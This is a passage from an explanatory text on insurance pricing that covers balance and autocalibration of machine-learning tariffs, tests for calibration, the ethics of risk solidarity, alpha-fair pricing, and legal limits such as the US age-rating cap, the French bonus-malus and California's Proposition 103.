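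Wüthrich (2022), in *The balance property in neural network modelling*, measured the effect on French motor data. His networks had three hidden layers and predicted the probability that a policy would have at least one claim. Of the 610,212 training policies, 5.007% did. He trained 50 networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, and stopped each after 40 passes through the data, roughly where a trial run began to overfit. Their average predictions ranged from about 4.5% (10% too low) to 5.6% (12% too high), whereas boosting without row sampling errs in only one direction.

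To restore balance, Wüthrich kept the trained hidden layers and refitted the output layer as a logistic regression, the GLM for yes-or-no outcomes. He used the ten outputs of the last hidden layer as rating factors and estimated their coefficients by maximum likelihood. Logistic regression uses a canonical link, so the refitted model balances exactly. The table shows results for the first three seeds, with deviance on 67,801 test policies as the loss.

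| Model | Test loss | Average prediction, training policies |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all | 0.4070 | 5.007% |
| Logistic regression on the original factors | 0.3901 | 5.007% |
| Network, seed 1 | 0.3813 | 5.144% |
| Network, seed 2 | 0.3810 | 4.803% |
| Network, seed 3 | 0.3824 | 4.916% |
| Refitted network, seed 1 | 0.3810 | 5.007% |
| Refitted network, seed 2 | 0.3806 | 5.007% |
| Refitted network, seed 3 | 0.3815 | 5.007% |

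Seeds 1 and 2 have almost the same test loss, but the second network's predictions add up to about 7% less. The refit corrects the level and slightly improves accuracy for all three seeds. Shifting only the intercept would also restore the total, but would fit the training data somewhat worse. The refit can overfit if the last hidden layer has many outputs. The modeller can then use a smaller layer, stop training sooner or penalize large coefficients. The penalty must exclude the intercept, or balance may fail again.

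Wüthrich also tried to enforce balance during training by adding a penalty when the average prediction differed from 5.007%. The strongest penalty brought the average to 5.012% but raised the test loss to 0.3911, higher than that of plain logistic regression. Training uses batches of 1,000 policies, and the penalty pulls each batch's average prediction towards the portfolio average, even if the batch contains many high-risk drivers.

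For claim counts, the same fix works with a Poisson GLM and a log link. For claim sizes, a gamma GLM with a log link would leave the refitted network unbalanced, so the actuary would also need one of the GLM corrections.

### Autocalibration

A premium can have the right total and still be wrong at every price. Autocalibration is a stricter requirement. If π(X) is the premium for a policyholder with features X, and Y is the claims cost, the tariff is autocalibrated if

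E[Y | π(X)] = π(X).

In an autocalibrated tariff, the customers who pay a given premium have average claims equal to that premium, so each such group finances itself. Averaging over all premiums gives E[Y] = E[π(X)], so total premiums also match total claims in expectation. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025), regard autocalibration as a minimal requirement for insurance pricing.

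Suppose the observed frequencies in the four-cell portfolio are the true ones. The multiplicative GLM charges young rural and old urban drivers for 0.133 claims a year, but drivers in both groups make only 0.10 each. They overpay by a third, although the GLM balances in total and within each category of age and region.

| | True frequency | Multiplicative GLM | GLM after recalibration | Tree split on age |
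|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Young, rural | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Old, urban | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Old, rural | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Autocalibrated | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Autocalibration rules out systematic transfers between customers who pay different prices, but it permits any transfer between customers who pay the same price. In the last column, the 200 young drivers' premiums exactly cover their 40 claims, but rural drivers in the group pay twice their expected cost and urban drivers pay two thirds of theirs. A flat rate of 0.15 for everybody would also be autocalibrated.

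### Two ways to recalibrate

An actuary can turn any fitted premium π into an autocalibrated one by replacing it with E[Y | π], the average claims of people charged π. That average is hard to estimate because a boosted model may give almost every customer a slightly different price.

Local regression solves this by grouping similar prices. To recalibrate a premium of €200, the actuary takes, say, the 5% of policies with premiums closest to €200 and divides their total claims by their total exposure. The actuary repeats this for every premium. Wide groups smooth over real differences, but narrow ones are more affected by chance. Denuit, Charpentier and Trufin used 5% in their main example and found that narrow groups gave less bias and a lower Poisson loss for the boosted trees. They also cite data scientist Nina Zumel's warning that a second model should not be trained on the same data as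 the first, because the first has already been fitted to the chance variation in those data.

Their French results show why one common factor may not be enough. The "common factor" column below uses the boosted predictions, each multiplied by 1.265, which gives them the same average as local regression.

| Predicted annual frequency | GLM | GLM, local regression | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, common factor | Boosted trees, local regression |
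|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Lowest tenth of policies are below | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Highest tenth of policies are above | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 0.175 |

The boosted trees priced low risks about right and undercharged high risks. Multiplying every premium by a common factor would correct the total, but it would overcharge low risks by about a quarter and still undercharge high risks. Local regression leaves the low premiums unchanged and raises the high ones by about 40%. It hardly changes the GLM's premiums.

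Isotonic recalibration does not require the actuary to choose a group size. The actuary sorts policies by their original premium and finds the non-decreasing sequence of new premiums that best fits the claims, measured by exposure-weighted squared error. Suppose four groups of equal exposure, in order of premium, have claim frequencies of 0.06, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.22. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average, 0.10. Each resulting group pays premiums equal to its observed claims, so the new tariff is both balanced and autocalibrated on the data used to fit it.

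In his 2026 guide, Wüthrich recommends isotonic regression for inspecting a tariff but thinks the result is often too crude for setting prices. Claims are so noisy that the method tends to merge policies into a few large steps. It also overfits at the lowest and highest premiums. For example, if the policies with the lowest premiums happen to have no claims, their new premium is zero.

Exact recalibration cannot raise the expected deviance, but an estimated correction may do so when there is little data. In their 2026 paper on balance and fairness, Denuit and colleagues report that autocalibration reduced the test deviance of a baseline premium by 6.7%, from 36,311 to 33,883.

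### Testing for autocalibration

When an actuary compares premiums with claims in price bands, the result can depend on where the bands are drawn. Denuit, Huyghe and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for auto-calibration with Lorenz and Concentration curves*, proposed a test without bands. It sorts policies from the lowest premium to the highest and keeps a running total of claims minus premiums. For an autocalibrated tariff, the expected running total is zero at every point.

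In the four-cell portfolio, old rural drivers come first under the multiplicative GLM, with 10 claims against 6.7 in the premium, so the running total of claims minus premium is +3.3. It falls to −3.3 after the two middle cells and returns to zero after the young urban drivers. The total ends at zero because of the balance property, but mispriced cells move it away from zero before then. The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero in either direction, scaled for the number of policies. The actuary compares this statistic with values from several hundred simulations using random numbers. With only 60 claims, a distance of 3.3 could easily be chance. Delong and Wüthrich note in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) that the need for simulation may put practitioners off, and they offer an alternative based on likelihoods.

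Denuit and colleagues applied their 2024 test to 500,000 Swiss motor policies with simulated claims, so they knew each policy's true claim frequency. The test rejected all four of their boosted-tree models. It did not reject a generalized additive model (GAM, a GLM with smooth curves for factors such as age) that used all eight rating factors. After local regression on data held back from the original fit, the test rejected none of the boosted models at the 5% level.

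Passing this test is weak evidence that a tariff is autocalibrated. Selim Gatti's *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, revised in November 2026, describes a test that was more powerful in most of the cases he examined. He divides the data into three parts and fits the tariff to the first. He then trains separate boosted trees on the first and second parts and notes at which premium levels they predict more claims than the tariff does, and at which they predict fewer. On the third part, he subtracts the premium from the claims for each policy, reverses the sign where he expects an overcharge, and divides the average by its standard error. If the tariff is autocalibrated, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is evidence that it is not.

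Gatti used the same Swiss policies and generated new claims 100 times for the second and third parts. With 60% of the policies in the first part, his test rejected a GLM, a GAM, two neural networks and two boosted models all 100 times. The 2024 test rejected the GLM only 29 times. Gatti's test rejected the true frequencies once, fewer than the five times expected by chance. He also applied isotonic recalibration to all six models.

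| Model | Average test statistic, original | Average test statistic, recalibrated | Rejections in 100, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 10.3 | 1.8 | 46 |
| GAM | 8.6 | 1.5 | 32 |
| Network, stopped early | 6.9 | 2.3 | 65 |
| Network, overfitted | 11.4 | 4.1 | 98 |
| Boosted trees, stopped early | 6.1 | 3.6 | 96 |
| Boosted trees, overfitted | 11.4 | 15.4 | 100 |

Recalibration helped every model except the overfitted boosted trees, which became worse. Isotonic recalibration never reverses the order of two premiums, so it cannot correct the wrong order that an overfitted model gives new customers. Gatti recalibrated on the same policies he used to fit the models, whereas the 2024 study held some back. This may explain part of the difference between their results.

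With 100,000 test policies, the new test can pick up small errors, so a rejection does not show how much money is at stake. The test rejected the boosted trees that Gatti had stopped early, although their predictions matched claims closely in a plot with ten price bands. An insurer would need to estimate the overcharge at each price before deciding whether it matters.

GLMs can also fail these tests. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting* applied the 2024 test at the 1% level to rescaled frequency models on five data sets. The GLM, XGBoost and CatBoost each failed it on the same three data sets.

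### Why autocalibrated premiums do not exaggerate risk differences

A balanced tariff can still exaggerate the differences between customers, which an autocalibrated tariff cannot do. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a true claim frequency of 0.10, and an overfitted model charges one group for a frequency of 0.08 and the other for 0.12. The total premium is right, but the two groups pay different prices for the same risk.

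Denuit, Charpentier and Trufin proved that autocalibrated premiums vary no more than the claims themselves. That limit is loose, because individual claims vary enormously, but the same argument gives a tighter one. Let μ(X) be the true expected cost of a policyholder with features X. The average claims of everyone who pays π equal the average of their true expected costs, so autocalibration implies that π = E[μ(X) | π]. Each premium is therefore an average of true costs, and averaging can only bring numbers closer together. Formally, Jensen's inequality states that g(average) ≤ average of g for any convex function g, meaning one that curves upwards. Applying it within each price group and then averaging over the groups gives

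E[g(π(X))] ≤ E[g(μ(X))] for every convex g.

With g(x) = x², the variance of the premiums cannot exceed the variance of the true expected costs, because both have the same mean. Another choice is g(x) = max(x − t, 0), the amount by which x exceeds a threshold t. If t is €500, the amounts by which premiums exceed €500 add up to no more than the amounts by which true expected costs exceed €500. The same holds at any other threshold.

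The guarantee covers the portfolio as a whole. In the tree split on age, premiums vary less than true frequencies (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.087), but young rural drivers still pay twice their expected cost. The theorem also assumes exact autocalibration on future customers, which an insurer can only approximate.

If one autocalibrated tariff is more dispersed than another for every convex g, it predicts at least as well, as measured by expected Poisson or gamma deviance. In the four-cell portfolio, the flat rate, the tree split on age and the true frequencies are all autocalibrated, and each predicts better than the one before. An actuary who chose among them by accuracy alone would pick the last, which has the largest price differences and makes young urban drivers pay three times as much as everyone else.

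## How far should low-risk policyholders pay for high-risk ones?

In the four-cell portfolio, a tariff based on expected cost charges young urban drivers for 0.30 claims a year and everyone else for 0.10. A flat tariff charges everyone for 0.15, so the lower-risk drivers pay 50% more than their expected cost. Both tariffs are balanced and autocalibrated, so the choice between them depends on who ought to bear the cost of high risks.

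### Chance, risk and income solidarity

All insurance involves chance solidarity. People with the same expected cost pay the same premium, and those who happen to claim less help pay for those who happen to claim more. Under risk solidarity, people with low expected costs also pay part of the costs of people with high expected costs. Under income solidarity, people with higher incomes pay more for the same cover. A state health scheme that takes 8% of wages collects €2,000 from someone who earns €25,000 and €4,000 from someone who earns €50,000, whatever their medical costs.

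In *Mutuality and solidarity*, the actuary David Wilkie links mutuality to commercial pools and solidarity to state social insurance. Members of a commercial pool pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring. State social insurance charges its members on some other basis, and Wilkie regards comprehensive, compulsory membership as essential to it.

Chance and risk solidarity can be measured. Let Y be a person's claims and Θ a variable that captures everything about that person's risk. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, give the standard split of the variance:

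Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ]).

The first term measures luck among people with identical risks, and the second measures differences in risk between people. For Poisson claim counts in the four-cell portfolio, the terms are 0.15 and 0.0075, so differences in risk make up about 5% of the variance. If everyone pays their expected cost, the insurer bears the variance from luck and the policyholders bear the variance from differences in risk. Under a flat rate, the insurer bears both.

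No insurer knows Θ, so in 1984 De Wit and Van Eeghen further divided the second term into a part that the insurer's data can explain and a part that they can't. An insurer that records only age can distinguish young drivers (0.20) from old ones (0.10), which accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.0075. De Wit and Van Eeghen call this part known-risk solidarity and the remaining 0.005 unknown-risk solidarity. The insurer can decide whether to charge for the known part, but drivers inevitably share the unknown part because nobody can see it. Each new rating factor makes some of the unknown part known, and the insurer must then decide whether to charge for it.

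### The case for charging expected cost

A household has a reason to fit a fire-resistant roof if doing so lowers its premium. In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz give this incentive to reduce risk as one of two reasons why society lets insurers classify people. The other is to charge groups according to their differing risks.

Risk-based prices also help keep low-risk customers in a voluntary market. Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, thinks this argument justifies less than its supporters suppose. Most people will pay somewhat more than their expected cost to avoid a large loss, and many renew their policies without shopping around. A few rough risk classes may be enough to keep low-risk customers insured, in which case adverse selection is no reason to refine prices further.

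Other defenders appeal to what policyholders deserve. The legal scholar Spencer Kimball held that an insurer should measure the burden each policyholder places on the fund and charge exactly that. Pantin replies that commerce has no such general rule. Delivery firms may charge more for longer distances, but many sellers charge the same price to customers who cost different amounts to serve.

Libertarians in the tradition of Robert Nozick object to forced transfers because they think people are entitled to the benefits of their natural advantages. They would let healthy people form their own insurance pool. Pantin finds this view unappealing because it would also rule out most redistribution through taxes. A more modest objection is that customers in a voluntary market have no selfish reason to pay for misfortunes that others have already suffered. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whom Pantin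 quotes, concludes that anyone who wants the law to make them pay is really arguing against having a market.

Pantin himself defends risk-based pricing on egalitarian grounds. He measures each customer's benefit from insurance as the most that customer would pay minus the price. In his example, Charles has a genetic disease and David is healthier, and each would pay up to 25% more than his expected medical costs for full cover. The last row of the table shows the prices that would give both men the same benefit.

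| | Charles | David |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Most he would pay | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Benefit at a flat price of $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Benefit when each pays his expected cost | $1,250 | $875 |
| Price that equalizes the benefit | $5,187.50 | $3,312.50 |

Insurance creates $2,125 of benefit in total. Pantin argues that neither man has the better claim to it, since the pool needs both, and risk-based prices divide it more equally than a flat price does.

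The last row is awkward for this argument. An exactly equal division would make Charles, the sick man, pay $187.50 more than his expected cost and so subsidize the healthy man, which few people would call fair.

The argument also holds only if everyone can afford their own expected cost. Suppose Charles can pay no more than $4,500. At the flat price he gains $250 and David gains $125, but at $5,000 Charles goes without insurance. Pantin assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to both men, and he leaves it to taxes and benefits to compensate Charles for his illness.

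### The case for risk solidarity

The main moral argument for risk solidarity is that people do not choose many of their risks. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which results from gambles people choose to take, from brute luck, which does not. Luck egalitarians hold that society should compensate people for bad brute luck. A risk-based premium instead makes a person with an inherited disease pay more for insurance, on top of having the illness.

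But banning every rating factor that people don't choose would not reliably help the unlucky. Pantin imagines poor families in modest homes beside fire-prone land and rich families who inherited mansions somewhere safer. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and that the modest homes are worth €100,000 with a 1% chance of burning down in a year, while the mansions are worth €1 million with a 0.2% chance. The expected annual cost is €1,000 for a modest home and €2,000 for a mansion. If insurers could use neither location nor home value, they would have to charge every family €1,500 to cover these costs, so the poor families would pay €500 more and the rich families €500 less.

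If insurers can use neither location nor value, everyone pays €1,500 and the poor are worse off. If they can use value but not location, and charge one rate per euro of value, the poor pay about €273 and the rich about €2,727.

The direction of the transfer is clearer for serious genetic disease. Pantin describes an argument by Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham that a ban on genetic pricing can sometimes redistribute more efficiently than taxes. Premiums adjust automatically to the extra cost, while a tax scheme would have to identify the carriers and decide how much to give each one. Logue and Avraham accept that people without the gene may leave the pool. The cost also falls on whoever happens to share a pool with the carriers.

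The legal scholar Tom Baker has argued that insurers effectively decide who gets housing, transport, healthcare and business opportunities. If so, people who cannot afford a premium that accurately reflects their risk can lose access to these as well as to insurance.

Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness*, observe that insurance becomes more of a social good and less of a commodity when it is compulsory or nearly so. Compulsion also weakens Heath's objection, which depends on customers being free to refuse the contract.

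Pantin would rather have governments meet basic needs through taxes, because he thinks redistribution through premiums undermines both markets and democratic legitimacy. He concedes that the case against risk-based pricing is strong where insurance regulation is the only politically possible way to meet those needs. By this reasoning, the case for solidarity is stronger in basic health cover than in yacht insurance.

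Supporters and critics of risk solidarity also disagree about what a pool is. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues point out that a commercial insurer's policies can look like separate agreements, in which each customer should pay only for their own risk. In social insurance, transfers between groups are normal.

Most people seem to accept some cross-subsidy from low-risk to high-risk policyholders, as long as prices broadly reflect risk. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) cites RAND research from 2024 in which the public held this view.

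### Expected cost depends on what the insurer records

An old urban driver in the four-cell portfolio has several expected costs, but the case for actuarial pricing assumes that each person has only one that an insurer could charge.

| Recorded features | Expected claims a year for an old urban driver |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Age only | 0.10 |
| Region only | 0.20 |
| Age and region | 0.10 |

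Every figure is the correct average for a group this driver belongs to, and each of the four tariffs is autocalibrated. More data do not move the price steadily in one direction. A probability for one person depends on the group used to calculate it, which philosophers call the reference-class problem.

Barry and Charpentier describe how actuaries make people look alike by choosing what to record and how to group it. They report a dispute from the 1980s in which American plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper motor claims because they drove fewer miles. A tariff based on sex and one based on mileage can both match claims on average, but only the one based on sex would undercharge a woman who drives long distances.

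Collecting ever more data would not produce a fair price, because fairness in insurance cannot simply mean the most accurate price possible. If an insurer could predict every accident, though Barry and Charpentier think some uncertainty will always remain, each driver's expected cost would equal their actual losses. Everyone would then pay for their own accidents, and chance solidarity would disappear along with risk solidarity.

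Actuaries could reply with De Wit and Van Eeghen's definition of the premium as E[Y | F], where F is the information the insurer has. This definition doesn't require anyone to know Θ. Once F is fixed, there is one correct expected cost, and claims data can show that a price is wrong. No way of grouping the four cells would justify charging an old urban driver for 0.25 claims. The coarser prices are also averages of the finer ones. For example, the 0.20 for urban drivers is the average of 0.30 and 0.10.

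This is a good answer to anyone who thinks actuarial prices are arbitrary, but insurers need other grounds for choosing which data to use. Thiery and Van Schoubroeck (2006), in *Fairness and Equality in Insurance Classification*, consider several, including whether people can control a risk, whether a factor causes it and how much the information costs to obtain.

They also describe an apparent conflict between human-rights law, which protects individuals, and insurance, which compares groups. In the 1983 *Norris* case on retirement benefits, an American judge wrote that "even a true generalization about class cannot justify class-based treatment". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all rating factors, because every rating factor treats people as members of a class.

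### Where choice and control matter

Many people who would gladly share the cost of an inherited disease would object to paying for someone else's recklessness. However, it is hard to decide which risks count as a choice.

It can be hard to tell whether people choose their risks, even for smoking, which insurers did not use in mortality tables until the 1980s. In 1958, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and the inclination to smoke. Barry and Charpentier point out that if he had been right, smokers' extra risk would have been outside their control. Some people choose to live in a flood zone, while others cannot afford a safer area. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz note that apparently voluntary habits may begin in childhood or result from addiction, and are often associated with poverty.

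Pantin concludes that arguments based on policyholders' control over their risk help only where nobody disputes that control. But an insurer can preserve an incentive to reduce risk without deciding who is to blame for it. Suppose a house in a fire-prone area has an expected cost of €1,000 a year, which a better roof would reduce to €700. The table compares two ways of subsidizing the owner.

| | Old roof | Better roof | Saving from the better roof |
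|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | €1,000 | €700 | €300 |
| Premium with a fixed subsidy of €400 | €600 | €300 | €300 |
| Premium with a cap of €600 | €600 | €600 | €0 |

The fixed subsidy lowers the premium but keeps the full discount for a better roof, while the cap removes that discount. But the fixed subsidy still makes it cheaper to move into the area. Limiting it to existing residents would avoid this, but would treat newcomers differently.

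Age is another special case because, although nobody controls it, a driver who lives long enough pays both the young and the old rate. Price differences by age therefore even out to some extent over a lifetime, whereas a surcharge for an inherited disease never does.

Driving data from sensors do not settle the question, because they record what people do but not how much choice they have. Someone who works night shifts, for example, has little choice about driving at night. Whether a factor causes accidents is separate from whether the driver can change it. Charpentier, Côté and Côté (2025), in *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing*, list causation as a principle of its own, alongside actuarial equity and solidarity.

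### Merging classes and transferring money

An insurer that wants young urban drivers to pay less can put them in the same class as drivers who cost less to insure, or keep the classes separate and transfer money between them. Suppose each cell has 100 drivers and a claim costs €2,000. Each tariff below collects €120,000, the expected cost of the 60 claims.

| Tariff, in claims per year | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural | Autocalibrated | Transfer to young urban drivers |
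|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | €0 |
| Half-way | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | No | €15,000 |
| Split on age | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | €20,000 |
| Flat | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes | €30,000 |

The half-way tariff fails autocalibration because drivers who pay for 0.225 claims make 0.30, and drivers who pay for 0.125 make 0.10. The flat rate passes, although it moves twice as much money between the two groups. Autocalibration therefore does not limit the size of a cross-subsidy.

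Merging classes also determines who pays. When the insurer merges young drivers into one class, young rural drivers contribute the whole €20,000, or €200 each, and old drivers contribute nothing. Under the half-way tariff, all 300 low-risk drivers contribute €50 each.

Merging whole cells cannot give young urban drivers a price of 0.225. The insurer could reach that price by putting 60 of the young rural drivers in their class, since 36 expected claims among 160 drivers is 0.225 each. That tariff would be autocalibrated, but those 60 would pay more than twice as much as 40 others with identical features.

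An insurer that intends a transfer should therefore not recalibrate the commercial premium afterwards, because that would turn the half-way tariff back into 0.30 and 0.10 and cancel the subsidy. It makes more sense to recalibrate the technical premium, then add the transfer as a separate, visible step. *That's Not Fair* (2025), a sociological study of insurance organisations, likewise separates risk-based modelling from any single definition of fairness.

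### Setting the degree of solidarity with α

Zhang and colleagues propose a model that lets an insurer or regulator choose a point between the two extremes. They divide the data into ordinary rating factors, x, and a restricted feature, d, such as sex. People with the same x form a risk class. Within each class, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest:

f(x, d) ≥ α × f(x, d′) for every pair of groups d and d′.

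If α is 0, the rule has no effect and each group pays its own expected cost. If α is 1, everyone in the class pays the same. A second condition, which the paper calls individual solvency, requires the premiums in each class to cover at least that class's expected claims. The model's tariff is the one with the smallest expected squared error among those that meet both conditions.

For a class with only two groups, the paper's worked example leads to a simple formula. Let μ_L and μ_H be the expected costs of the low-risk and high-risk groups, and p_L and p_H their shares of the class. If α is no higher than μ_L/μ_H, each group pays its expected cost. Above that level,

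f_H = (α p_L μ_L + p_H μ_H) / (α² p_L + p_H) and f_L = α f_H.

In the paper's example, the groups are equally large, their expected costs are 10 and 100, and α is 0.5. The premiums are 42 and 84, which average 63, while expected claims average 55. The tariff is solvent but not balanced, because the solvency condition sets a minimum income but no maximum. Under the formula, the high-risk group receives only α euros for every euro the low-risk group overpays, and the insurer keeps the rest.

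The four-cell portfolio gives a similar result if all 400 drivers form one class and the restricted feature is being both young and urban. The last two columns show what the prices would be if the solvency condition required premiums to equal expected claims exactly.

| α | Young urban | Everyone else | Claims paid for (60 expected) | Young urban, balanced | Everyone else, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
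| 1/3 or less | 0.300 | 0.100 | 60.0 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1/2 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 64.3 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| 5/9 | 0.242 | 0.135 | 64.6 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 4/5 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 62.9 | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 60.0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

With exact balance, α = 5/9 gives the half-way tariff. Under the original model, every driver pays about 7.7% more with the same degree of equality.

In another of the paper's examples, 90% of the class is low-risk. With the same costs and α, the premiums are about 22.3 and 44.6, while a flat price would be 19. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the low-risk group pays more than the flat price here. The high-risk group also pays more, so every customer would be better off with full solidarity. Exact balance would bring the premiums down to about 17.3 and 34.5.

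The paper proves that the optimal tariff exists and is unique if every group has a positive expected cost and appears in every class. Each premium then lies within the range of expected costs in its class, and a riskier group never pays less than a safer one. If claims and premiums are also bounded, another theorem gives a limit on how much the constraints can reduce accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 simulated policies and on American health insurance data, fitting small neural networks under the two constraints. In the simulated policies, sex was the restricted feature, and age and smoking were ordinary factors.

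| Test squared error | α = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated policies | 1,659 | 1,660 | 1,697 | 3,350 | 7,039 | 12,798 |
| Health insurance | 10.41 | 10.41 | 10.41 | 10.41 | 10.70 | 17.03 |

In the simulation, accuracy hardly changes until α passes 0.4. In every class, the sex that is cheaper to insure costs at least 36% as much as the other, so an α below 0.36 does not affect any price. In the health data, even α = 0.8 reduces accuracy only slightly.

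The study also compares its tariff with the discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues, which averages the best estimate over the restricted feature. On the simulated data, the α-fair tariff had a positive solvency margin at every α, while the discrimination-free price had a margin of −9.87. This comparison overstates the α-fair tariff's advantage, because part of its margin is the built-in overcharge. Sex is independent of age and smoking in the simulation, so an exact discrimination-free price would break even. Its shortfall must therefore come from errors in the fitted network or chance in the sample, and an ordinary balance correction could remove it on the fitting data.

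The model can transfer money only within a risk class. If age is an ordinary factor and region is the restricted one, young drivers pay for 0.20 claims and old drivers for 0.10 when α = 1, so old drivers never help pay for young ones. Zhang and colleagues call this price, E[Y | X], solidarity-fair. Yet an insurer that had never recorded region would charge the same prices and could call them actuarially fair. Which name fits depends on whether an insurer ought to use region.

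The paper suggests choosing α by plotting squared error against it, which shows how much accuracy is lost at each degree of solidarity. It considers a higher α easier to defend where the error stays low. This approach makes solidarity easier to justify where groups differ little in cost and little money changes hands, although high-risk people need help most where the differences are large.

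## How do laws and regulators limit what a high risk can be charged?

US health insurers may charge the oldest adults no more than three times what they charge the youngest for the same plan. This limit sets α at 1/3 for age in the notation of α-fair pricing. Other laws restrict the data insurers may use, require them to accept customers they would rather refuse, or ban charges unrelated to risk. When a rule lowers the price for high-risk people, other policyholders usually pay the difference.

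### Caps on how steeply prices rise with risk

The three-to-one limit on age comes from the Affordable Care Act and has applied to most policies for individuals and small employers since January 2014. According to *Market Rating Reforms*, a guide from CMS, the federal agency that administers the rules, premiums may vary only with age, tobacco use (by at most 1.5 to 1), family size and geography. PolicyRisk's *Fair Health Insurance Premiums*, a copy of the statute updated in April 2026, gives the same limits. Insurers therefore can't charge someone with diabetes more than a healthy person of the same age. For the same plan and area, they can charge a smoker in the oldest group at most 4.5 times (3 × 1.5) as much as a non-smoker in the youngest adult group.

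Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers in three age groups, and the oldest cost five times as much as the youngest. The cap cuts the oldest group's premium from $12,000 to $7,200. The insurer collects $4,800 less from each of them, or $960,000 less in total, which is 22.2% of its premium income under the cap.

| Age group | Customers | Expected cost | Cap, no correction | All premiums raised | Middle group kept at cost |
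|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,933 | $3,360 |
| Middle | 400 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $5,867 | $4,800 |
| Oldest | 200 | $12,000 | $7,200 | $8,800 | $10,080 |
| Total | 1,000 | $5.28m | $4.32m | $5.28m | $5.28m |

Raising every premium by 22.2% restores balance and keeps the ratio at three to one. The ceiling for the oldest rises with the premium for the youngest, to $8,800. The oldest then save $3,200 each, while the youngest each pay $533 more and customers in the middle group each pay $1,067 more. If the insurer instead keeps the middle group's premium at cost, the youngest pay 40% more and the oldest save only $1,920. Both tariffs obey the cap, so the cap alone does not determine how much each group pays.

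US federal guidance published by the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation describes a standard age curve, which fixes the ratio between the premiums for any two ages. Unless a state has its own rule, an insurer can correct a shortfall only by raising premiums at every age by the same proportion.

Some countries go further and use community rating, under which everyone who buys the same health cover pays the same premium whatever their risk (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*). In Australia, health insurers may not price by health status, age or past claims. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, premiums may vary only with the plan's benefits and family composition.

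France limits how much a driver's past accidents can change their premium. Every motor insurer must multiply the customer's reference premium by a coefficient, known as the bonus-malus, that starts at 1. Under the clause in French Business Law's *Article Annexe à l'article A121-1 of the French Insurance Code*, the coefficient falls by 5% after each claim-free year and rises by 25% for each claim in which the driver was fully at fault, within limits of 0.50 and 3.50. Service-Public's *Bonus-malus in automobile insurance*, the French government's guide, shows a new driver reaching the minimum after 13 claim-free years. Six fully at-fault claims without a claim-free year in between would take a new driver to the maximum.

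A coefficient above 1 returns to 1 after two consecutive claim-free years. If the reference premium is €1,000, a driver at the maximum coefficient of 3.5 pays €3,500, then €3,320 after one claim-free year and €1,000 after the second.

The ceiling does not cap the whole price, because each insurer sets its own reference premium based on the vehicle, the area and how the customer uses the car. Insurers may also add a surcharge for new drivers. Service-Public's *Car insurance*, which officials last verified in March 2026, puts the maximum at 100% in the first year, or 50% for those who learned through accompanied driving. The surcharge halves after one claim-free year and disappears after two. With a reference premium of €500, a new driver with no accidents pays up to €1,000 at first and €450 two years later. Separate surcharges apply to aggravating circumstances, such as three or more at-fault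 claims in a year, and can together reach 400% of the reference premium, according to French Business Law.

In a 1990s reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government calculated that the 25% increase was too small for statistical balance. There was one increase for every 11 reductions, so the increase would have to be about 55%. If 12 drivers start with a coefficient of 1, after a year 11 are at 0.95 and one is at 1.25. The total is then 11.70, so the average coefficient has fallen by 2.5%. An increase of 55% would keep the total at 12.

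Insurers have to recover that 2.5% through the reference premium, which raises the price for everybody. The calculation does not show that a driver who has just had an accident is a 55% worse risk. To show that, an insurer would have to compare the later claims of drivers who had accidents with those of drivers who did not.

### Which factors may count, and how much

California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, ranks the factors that insurers use to set motor premiums. The driver's safety record comes first, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, current to January 2026. Insurers can also use optional factors that the state's insurance commissioner has approved, but these rank below the first three and must have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Using an unapproved factor counts as unfair discrimination,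 however well it predicts claims. Drivers who qualify as good drivers can buy from any insurer they choose, at a rate at least 20% below what they would otherwise pay.

To enforce the ranking, the California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.8* gives each factor a weight:

weight = Σ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B.

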